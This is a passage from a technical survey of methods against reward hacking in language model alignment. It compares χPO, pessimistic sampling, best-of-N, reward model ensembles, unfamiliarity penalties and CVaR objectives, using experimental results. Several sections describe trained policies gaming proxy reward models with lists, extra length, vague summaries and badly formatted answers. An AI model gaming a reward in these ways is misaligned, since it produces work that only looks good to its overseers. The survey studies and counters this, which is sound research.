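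Huang, Zhan and colleagues optimised this objective without a separate reward model by adapting direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO relies on the fact that, for the ideal KL-penalised policy, score = β log w up to a constant. It substitutes this expression into the usual loss for fitting a reward model, and so trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Their method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w. Raising w from 1 to 100 at β = 0.1 takes a score difference of 0.46 under DPO and 10.4 under χPO. They kept the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty sets some probabilities to exactly zero, and those outputs' scores could then no longer be recovered from the policy.

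The paper has a small example with four possible answers. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5, and nearly all the rest of the time it gives a worthless one. The other two answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, have probability 0.0005 each. About one in seven datasets of 1,000 preference pairs contains neither rare answer, so the fitted scores may rank them in the wrong order. If they do, then at β = 0.05 the DPO policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, for a true reward of 0.02. The χPO policy gives it 0.5% of the time and gets a true reward of 0.50, twice the reference policy's 0.25. But DPO with β = 0.15 would get 0.47, so most of the damage here comes from a badly chosen β. The paper's appendix has a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every β.

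The experimental results are consistent with this. Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to write summaries and used GPT-4o to compare the summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at the usual setting (first row). χPO degrades much less than DPO with long training and a small β, though four passes at β = 0.05 hurt it too. Part of this advantage again comes from stronger regularization, since χPO stays closer to the reference policy than DPO does at the same β.

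### Sampling from the penalised policy

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty without training anything. InferenceTimePessimism, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, approximately samples from the linear-weight policy above:

1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (score − λ)/β) averages 1 over the sample.
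3. Go through the outputs in turn, accepting each with probability (score − λ)/(S − λ), where S is the highest possible score. Outputs that score below λ have no chance.
4. Return the first accepted output.

This is rejection sampling. A higher score only raises an output's chance of acceptance, and the search stops at the first accepted output. In the invented example from the first section, where the top 1% of scores are faulty, β = 0.06 gives λ ≈ 0.65. An output that scores 0.8 then has a 42% chance of acceptance, and the search takes about six draws on average. The expected true reward is about 0.81, slightly above best-of-N's peak of 0.796.

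The method's pessimism is limited. It has no estimate of which scores are unreliable, so it keeps the reward model's ranking, even for faulty outputs. It only avoids putting too much probability on any small group of outputs.

In best-of-N, a larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good output but weakens the restraint on the policy. Huang, Block and colleagues show that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss relative to the target is at most C/N + ε√N when rewards run from 0 to 1. The second term is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound again, since 1 + χ² is at most N for best-of-N. Choosing N to minimize the total gives a bound proportional to ε^(2/3), and they prove that on some problems no choice of N does better.

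With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism has a loss proportional to ε. At ε = 0.001, its loss is roughly 0.001 rather than 0.01. It needs more draws, about 1/ε rather than ε^(−2/3), which is 1,000 rather than 100. No method that only samples and scores outputs can reach this loss with fewer than about 1/ε draws.

InferenceTimePessimism is optimal in a worst-case sense. Every algorithm of this type loses at least ε√C/4 on some problem, and with the right β, InferenceTimePessimism matches that bound up to a constant factor. But the right β depends on both ε and C, which a developer would rarely know.

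The claim that pessimistic sampling does not degrade with N also needs qualifying. For a fixed β, the guarantee sets a floor on true reward that holds for every sufficiently large N, but true reward may start above that floor and fall towards it. Once N is large enough to approximate the penalised policy, further draws have little effect. The floor can also be low. In the invented example, β = 0.0005 gives a true reward of about 0.47 however large N gets, well below the 0.692 of a single random draw. The risk now lies in choosing β badly rather than N, which is still an improvement because a developer can choose N by compute budget alone.

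### Results by task and reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The four reward models ranged in size from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model).

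The table gives some of the results at N = 8,192. Each cell has the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N.

| Policy and task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |
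| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −1.9 / −4.9 | 9.9 / 5.3 | 20.2 / 20.0 | 12.7 / 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.3 / −20.1 | 46.2 / 47.5 | 129.6 / 133.1 | 91.4 / 102.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | 16.8 / 16.8 | 21.8 / 20.5 | 46.6 / 44.1 | 46.9 / 52.9 |

Whether InferenceTimePessimism beat best-of-N depended mostly on the reward model. Across all 44 combinations in the paper, InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in 20 of the 22 that used the two smaller reward models, while best-of-N was ahead in 14 of the 22 that used the two larger ones. Many, but not all, of these differences are within the margin of error. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, best-of-N produced a clear loss under OASST where InferenceTimePessimism produced a small gain, but under ARMO-RM InferenceTimePessimism scored about ten points lower than best-of-N.

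One GSM8K question shows why caution could hurt. When ARMO-RM scored a small Gemma model's answers, only correct answers got the highest scores, so drawing more answers was safe. OASST's scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped much more.

The table's comparison is biased towards InferenceTimePessimism because it uses that method's best β but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. When Huang, Block and colleagues also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally. They expected this on tasks with only right and wrong answers, because a target that picks evenly among correct answers raises all their probabilities by the same factor, which makes best-of-N nearly optimal. A small, 128-prompt trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

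### When only comparisons count

Many qualities have no natural scale, so people can say which of two essays is better, but not by how many points. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) therefore measures success by win rate, the chance that a selected output beats a random one from the reference policy. Block also co-wrote the earlier InferenceTimePessimism paper, whose conclusion this one partly reverses.

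By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared policy can be worse than a simpler alternative by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β. Win rate and best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores, but the chi-squared policy's linear weights also depend on their size. Sriraman and Block also read the original experiments less favourably, saying that tuned best-of-N was mostly either more accurate or needed fewer samples.

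Best-of-N can still hack the score when N is too large. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss from hacking grows with N times the share of ordinary pairs that the reward model misranks, so if it misranks even 2% of them, the bound guarantees nothing by N = 50. They instead draw N outputs and pick at random from the top-scoring fraction 1/M. M then controls how cautious the rule is, and N can grow freely. With M = 5, this rule reaches the ceiling of 0.820 in the invented example. But someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a fall in performance at large N is not a concern.

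## Lowering scores where the reward model is uncertain

Distance penalties, softer selection and InferenceTimePessimism all leave a faulty output ranked first if it has the highest score. To lower its rank, a designer needs evidence about which scores to distrust. Researchers have mostly looked for that evidence in disagreement among several reward models, and more recently in how unfamiliar an output is to a single reward model.

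### Three rules for combining scores

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the members' scores for an output into one score:

- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared deviation of the scores from their mean.

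Suppose five reward models score three outputs as follows.

| Output | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad answer that fools one member | 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the second output above the good answer because one very high score raises its average. The other two rules rank the second output below the good answer. All three rules rank the third output first.

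A reward model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well. Such constants never change which output has the highest mean score across an ensemble, but they can change the variance and which member gives the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

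### Ensembles and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Most experiments used five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

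They ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 draws. With clean labels, the ensembles got about 30% more true reward than single reward models did on average, and with noisy labels the gain was up to 75%. These figures come from the largest budget, where the true reward from a single model is already past its peak. True reward never declined under the minimum and variance rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

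Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline in true reward but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to either rule stopped the decline with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced true reward a good deal.

Disagreement during training helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean score, but only about 20% when it optimised the variance rule with λ = 0.1. Under the mean, the policy had evidently drifted towards outputs that some members scored too highly.

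### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They used human preference data instead of a gold model, and they varied the source of the differences between ensemble members. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

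The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they often gave their highest scores to different outputs. When the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, scored 64 summaries of each Reddit post, two models that shared a pretraining run gave the same summary the top score 43% of the time, compared with only 26% for two models from different runs.

As expected, ensembles did better when their members differed more. A larger reward model judged how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the reference policy. The win rate was 85.3% when a single reward model picked the best summary, 87.3% with the mean of five models that shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% with the mean of five pretrained separately. Using the minimum of those last five instead of their mean lowered the win rate to 88.3%. On this task, the cautious rules slightly beat the mean only with smaller reward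 models.

Reinforcement learning was again a harder test for the ensembles. The table shows the true reward, as judged by the larger model, for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| KL penalty β | Single reward model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
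| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Separate pretraining raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The figures in all three columns may overstate performance, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on this data, to compare the answers, they found more hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

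They then looked for tricks the policies had learned. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue answers in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Policies rewarded for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could contradict the source. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements.

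Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. Near the boundary, small differences between the reward models change which responses they classify as good. Far from the data, the models may all extrapolate the same weak correlation in the same direction, and optimisation moves the policy into these regions.

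*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, the policy trained on their mean score converges to the policy for the true reward as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, the trained policy converges to the policy for the biased reward.

Training each member on different data can also make their errors less alike. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits a preference dataset into separate parts and trains one DPO policy on each. The method, PEPO, gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any member assigns it, after correcting for each member's scale. It samples from this distribution by drawing an answer from one member and accepting it more often when the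 others also give it a high probability. For finite sets of prompts and answers, the amount of data PEPO needs depends only on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. In experiments, it improved on DPO for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Splitting the data protects against accidents of sampling but not against biases the annotators share, such as a liking for lists, because every part of the dataset will reflect them.

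### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance rule from a single formula. This suggests there may be a principled basis for choosing between them and for setting λ.

They treat the reward r of an output as uncertain, with some distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p by a worse distribution Q, but pays β × KL(Q‖p) for doing so. The output's cautious score is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

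minimum over Q of (mean of r under Q + β × KL(Q‖p)) = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. The proof is the one for the ideal KL-penalised policy with a sign reversed, so the adversary's best choice is p reweighted by exp(−r/β).

The three rules follow from the size of β:

- If β is very large, any change to p costs too much, and the score is the mean.
- If β is close to zero, changes are nearly free. The adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum.
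- In between, expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives mean − variance/(2β) + further terms, which depend on skewness and other details of the distribution's shape. Dropping the further terms leaves the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For a Gaussian distribution those terms are zero, so the rule is exact.

In most ensembles, the members' scores are not Gaussian on the outputs that matter. One example is the answer above that one member overrated, which received scores of 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

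| β | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | −13.8 |

The full formula always gives a value between the lowest score and the mean, but the variance rule can give one far below every member's score, which no reweighting of those scores could produce. Here it does so because one member gave a high score, even though that is no evidence that the other four scores are too high. The low result does no harm when the answer is bad, but the rule would treat an excellent answer the same way if only one member scored it highly.

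Hahami and colleagues also warn that variance estimates from so few members are unreliable. For Gaussian scores, the relative error of an estimate from k members is about √(2/(k−1)). This is 71% with five members, and reducing it to 20% would take 51. Best-of-N makes the problem worse because it tends to favour outputs whose five scores happen to lie close together. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, since estimates of the higher terms from five members are even less reliable.

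Their suggestion for λ is more doubtful. For simplicity, they give the adversary the same β as the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two can differ. In Coste's PPO experiments the KL penalty was 0.01, which would make λ equal to 50. The run described above used a λ of 0.1, which is 500 times smaller. Hahami and colleagues think a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, but they report no training runs that test their own value. For heavy-tailed reward distributions, they suggest a quantile-based measure such as CVaR instead.

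The derivation also shows that lowering the score of an uncertain output is a modelling choice. A standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem gives β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises an output's score when its reward is uncertain. The lower score comes from assuming an adversary, and reward hacking is a good reason to make that assumption.

### How many independent judges an ensemble contains

All of these rules take the spread of the members' scores as a measure of error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out when it is one. Suppose that each of k judges scores an output as its true quality plus an error, that the errors have variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Then

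variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ),

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − 1/k)(1 − ρ).

As the correlation ρ between members' errors rises, the ensemble's mean becomes less reliable while its members agree more. The mean of k members has the same error variance as the mean of k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones, and that number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many members are added.

An error shared by every judge cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, long answers may really be one point better or the judges may all have the same bias, and the scores would be identical either way. Penalties for disagreement therefore need a further assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the average size of the reward error is bounded by an increasing function of the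 measured uncertainty. A large shared error with no disagreement violates this assumption.

Afrin and Shihab also show that if the errors have light, Gaussian-like tails, best-of-N on the mean score overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v log N) on average, apart from a constant for the prompt. In the Gaussian case, v is the variance of the mean error. With four independent judges, it would take about a million draws for this bound to reach its level for a single judge at 32 draws. With a panel equivalent to only 1.5 independent judges, it would take about 180.

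They scored answers from two small language models with a panel of four reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They estimated that the four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones (1.56 for one language model's answers and 1.49 for the other's). If the judges are equally noisy, that implies a correlation of 0.52 to 0.56 between them, and adding more similar judges would never make the panel worth two independent ones.

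The estimate may be too low because it relies on a reward model held out from the panels as a proxy for true quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in such a proxy is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share. The proxies were imperfect, since the rank correlation between two of them was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

A separate test avoids that problem by using correctness as the true reward. Five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The choice of rule made little difference, as the judges picked a correct answer for 13 problems with the minimum, 13 with the uncertainty penalty and 12 with the plain mean. Only about 3% of the generated answers were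 correct, so the test could easily have missed a real but modest difference between the rules.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Eisenstein and colleagues ended by asking for methods that explicitly measure how far outputs have moved from the preference data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proposes a method close to this that uses one reward model instead of five.

The idea comes from exploration in reinforcement learning. A "curious" agent trains a small network to predict some features of the situations it meets, and receives a bonus wherever the prediction is poor, since a poor prediction suggests that the situation is new. Yu, Wu and Block turn the bonus into a penalty and call the result caution:

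1. Sample ordinary answers from the reference policy. No labels are necessary.
2. Run them through the reward model and record its internal features, here the output of its tenth layer.
3. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce those features from the text.
4. At selection time, compute the squared distance between the predicted and actual features of each candidate, and subtract a multiple of it from the candidate's score.

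The reference policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was a DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two test sets differed from its training data. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard has a mix of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell in the table gives the peak accuracy over all N, then the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

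| Task | Reward score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Caution beats plain best-of-N on every task, and on GSM8K it also beats best-of-N at its best N, which InferenceTimePessimism mostly failed to do in its own tests. Surprisingly, on the two unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the reward score altogether worked better than combining it with the penalty (last column).

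### What the penalty detects

At the weight Yu, Wu and Block used, the penalty largely replaced the reward model rather than correcting it. Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward score back to the penalty lowered performance by 11 points, which they attribute to spurious correlations that dominate when problems are much harder than those the reward model was trained on.

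The penalty alone also did better than chance. On BigBench-Hard, the most predictable of 512 answers was correct 22.1% of the time, while a random draw is correct at most about 17.3% of the time. That limit is the lowest of the three methods' peak accuracies, and it applies because all three return the same random draw at N = 1. Typicality therefore carries some information about correctness, even in a domain the predictor was not trained on.

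The paper's case studies suggest that that information concerns the answer's format. The prompt told the model to finish with its numerical answer after a row of hash signs. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was a long, wrong solution that ignored this instruction, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues say the penalty favours answers that follow the format, and note that on easy problems most answers contain the right number but not all present it as asked.

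Format could explain much of the BigBench-Hard result too. Many of the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so guessing would get far more than 1.7% right. An accuracy that low suggests most of the selected outputs contained no answer the grader could extract, either because they ignored the format or because they reached the length limit before giving an answer. A reward model that gives higher scores to long explanations would select such outputs more often as N grows.

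These gains are real, since following the format is part of the task. But a developer could get them more easily by discarding every answer without the required ending, and the paper does not test this. Without that comparison, the results are weak evidence that the method can detect subtler hacking, such as a fluent argument with a hidden mistake.

Typicality is also a limited guide to quality, because it favours what the model usually does. It should help when unusual answers are mostly malformed or rambling. It should hurt when the best answer is an unusual one, such as an original proof, or when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

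### Weights, features and the predictor's size

Yu and colleagues tested how much the penalty's strength matters by varying its share of the combined score from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). They also tried random network distillation, the older form of the idea, in which the predictor must match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model. These are the GSM8K accuracies at N = 512.

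| Penalty's share | Reward model features | Random-network features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Penalty weights of 0.6 and above work about equally well on this task, so the method needs little tuning here, though a small penalty achieves almost nothing. The best weight for one task can still be wrong for another, as the BigBench-Hard result shows. The appendix gives the standard weight as 0.2 in its text and 0.8 in its table, but only 0.8 fits the headline result of 81.1%.

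Random features recovered less than 4 points, while the reward model's own features recovered nearly 10. Evidently, the features have to represent something about an answer's content for errors in predicting them to be very informative. The reward model's internal layers distinguish useful answers from useless ones to some extent, even where its final score does not.

Larger predictors had half the prediction error of the lightweight ones but did worse at N = 512, reaching 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. A predictor that is too accurate can also reproduce the features of strange outputs, so the penalty no longer detects them. The method therefore depends on a predictor that generalises badly by about the right amount, and ordinary training metrics won't show a developer what that amount is.

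### The assumptions behind the theorem

Yu, Wu and Block also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where outputs are Gaussian vectors. The true reward is linear and depends only on the part of the vector in a small subspace. The reward model is also linear, and it is exactly right inside the subspace but wrong outside it. The predictor trains only on vectors from the subspace, so its error on a new output measures how far that output lies from the subspace.

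Under these assumptions, a sufficiently strong penalty cancels the reward model's error. The expected loss relative to the best of the N outputs then stays below a fixed amount. Since the best output's reward grows like √(log N), the share of it lost shrinks towards zero. Best-of-N loses a constant share, which is 29% if the error varies as much as the true reward.

The theorem assumes that true reward and error are independent Gaussians, so best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, only more slowly than it could. It therefore doesn't cover declines like the fall from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, which caution is supposed to prevent.

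Two of the assumptions also favour caution. First, true reward depends only on the subspace, so an output is never unfamiliar merely because it is excellent, and the penalty does not count against it for being excellent. Second, the predictor trains on vectors free of the features that mislead the reward model, whereas in the experiments it trained on the reference policy's answers. If those answers contain a common flaw that the reward model rewards, the predictor learns to expect the flaw, and the penalty does not correct for it.

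## Objectives based on CVaR, quantiles and variance

The minimum and variance rules for ensembles measure the bad cases among several reward models' scores for one output. Designers can also measure bad cases among other scores, such as those of a policy's different outputs or different people's ratings. Whether this helps against reward hacking depends mainly on which scores they use.

Take ten outcomes that score 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, with a mean of 6.

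- A quantile objective maximises the score at a fixed rank from the bottom. The 20% quantile here is 5.
- CVaR at the 20% level is the average of the worst fifth, here 2.5.
- A mean-minus-variance objective subtracts a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 0.5, the result is 6 − 0.5 × 5.2 = 3.4.

If the worst outcome dropped from 0 to −10, the quantile would still be 5, but CVaR would fall to −2.5 and the mean minus half the variance to −8.1.

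CVaR looks awkward to optimise, because the outcomes that make up the worst fifth change with the policy. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard formula that gets around this:

CVaR at level α = maximum over η of (η − mean of max(0, η − score)/α).

For a fixed η, the bracket is the mean of an altered score that rises with the original score up to η and is flat above it, so any method that can raise a mean can optimise it. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies this idea to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps, and combines CVaR with the mean. Sampling still takes a lot of compute, because at the 5% level simple sampling discards 19 of every 20 outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes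 this difficulty as central.

### What the risk ranges over

Suppose a hack always scores 10 on the proxy, while honest answers are equally likely to score anything from 4 to 8. The hack's mean score is 4 points higher. CVaR, taken here as the average of the worst fifth of outputs, widens that lead to 5.6 points, because the hack still scores 10 and the honest answers average 4.4. A variance penalty also favours the hack, because its score never varies.

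With a fixed reward model and no distance penalty, the policy that always gives the top-scoring output for a given prompt maximises the mean, every quantile, CVaR and mean minus variance. The maximisation over η raises the level at which the altered score goes flat as the policy's scores rise, so the flat part doesn't act as a fixed cap on high scores. Measuring risk over outputs discourages a hack only if the hack's own proxy score is erratic. If it scored 0 on 15% of attempts and 10 on the rest, its mean would still be 8.5, but its worst-fifth average would be 2.5.

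Now let five reward models score one hack and one honest answer.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst fifth | Worst two-fifths | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Honest | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

CVaR over reward models at the 20% level scores the honest answer clearly above the hack. The two tie at 40%, and the hack scores better at higher levels.

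The same reasoning applies to other choices.

| Risk over | A hack looks bad if |
|---|---|
| The policy's outputs | its proxy score is sometimes low |
| Prompts | it scores badly on some kinds of prompt |
| Annotators | some people dislike it |
| Reward criteria | it fails at least one scored criterion |
| Plausible reward functions | at least one of them rates it low |

Few researchers have tested these objectives by tracking true reward as optimisation against a fallible proxy gets stronger. The experiments on RVPO and robust regret optimisation, described below, come closest. Other experiments mostly compare finished systems, often by their worst scores from automatic judges.

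### Outputs, questions and opponents

Safety research often measures risk over a policy's own outputs. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a cost model to score how harmful each output is. They push the whole distribution of costs to be no worse than the reference policy's, instead of limiting the average cost. The aim is that the policy is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm. This covers rare disasters that an average would hide, provided that the cost model scores them as harmful.

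Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, take risk over questions as well as answers, and use it for exploration. When developers train a model on automatically checked answers, it often becomes confident early and stops trying new approaches. RiskPO shifts the training towards questions the model does badly on:

1. Group the questions into bundles of five, so that each bundle scores between 0 and 5.
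2. Keep a running estimate of the 20% and 80% quantiles of bundle scores.
3. Give an extra correct answer more than the normal weight in bundles below the lower quantile, the normal weight between the quantiles, and no weight above the upper one.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RiskPO reached an average accuracy of 46.7% on six hard mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for the best competing method and 40.4% for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer relative to others to the same question. On the AIME 2024 competition, RiskPO scored 33.3% against that competing method's 26.6%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. When Ren and colleagues reversed the weighting to favour the best bundles, accuracy on an easier test rose from 52% to only 54% after step 50, compared with 56% for the cautious version.

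Bundling matters a great deal, since without it average accuracy on two easier tests was 65.8%, slightly below GRPO's 66.6%. Ren and colleagues argue that bundling provides a training signal even on questions the model always gets wrong. But for such a question, the bundle's score depends only on the other four answers, so the signal is zero on average. These experiments used answer correctness itself as the reward, which leaves little room for hacking, so they can't show whether the objective prevents it.

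In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train a policy against an opponent, which is a copy of the policy, to give answers that a preference model favours over the opponent's. They replace the average over the opponent's answers with CVaR or with the entropic formula from the previous section. Their framework can also apply these risk measures over prompts, sampled responses, and groups such as annotators or types of harm. With their loss, applying them over prompts or sampled responses affects only the course of training, while applying them over groups or opponents changes the policy that training is meant to reach.

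They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers labelled for helpfulness and harm. A policy won on a prompt only if a language-model judge preferred its answer and a cost model rated it safer. The table gives percentage win rates on the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness conflicts with safety | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
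| Mean | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic (τ = 10) | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

The entropic objective did best throughout. CVaR helped on the first two sets of prompts but did slightly worse than the mean objective on the two harm sets. On random prompts, training on the worst 12.5% of cases scored lower than training on the worst 25%, even when scored on the worst 12.5%, perhaps because a narrower tail leaves fewer samples to learn from. The uncertainties are about 5 to 12 points, so most of these differences could be noise. Horwitz and colleagues conclude that caution did not reduce average performance, but they compared finished policies, which does not show how the objectives would perform under stronger optimisation.

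### Disagreement between people

An average rating doesn't show whether half the audience liked an answer and half hated it. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduces a reward model that predicts a distribution of ratings instead of one number. The model estimates evenly spaced quantiles for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a second network weights the attributes for each prompt. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the model learns a value that about 10% of ratings fall below.

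The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. ARMO-RM, a similar model that predicts single numbers, scored 90.8. Dorka then trained a policy to maximise the average of −exp(−λ × rating), which gives low ratings extra weight, and found that it produced fewer very bad responses. This result does not show whether quality would hold up under longer training.

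The predicted spread represents variation in ratings, which can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong. The method also loses some variation because it combines attributes by averaging their quantiles. If helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weights, and an answer were certain to get 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, every combined quantile would be 5 and the policy's objective would have no spread to penalise.

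*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement to choose among a fixed set of candidate answers, without training. The basic method picks the answer with the highest entropic score across raters. A variant, DARC-ε, picks the answer with the least disagreement among those within ε of that score.

In a test with human raters, one group's ratings guided the selection, and the table gives a second group's ratings of the result. The worst tenth means the worst tenth of prompts, so this is CVaR over prompts, although the selection rule measured risk across raters.

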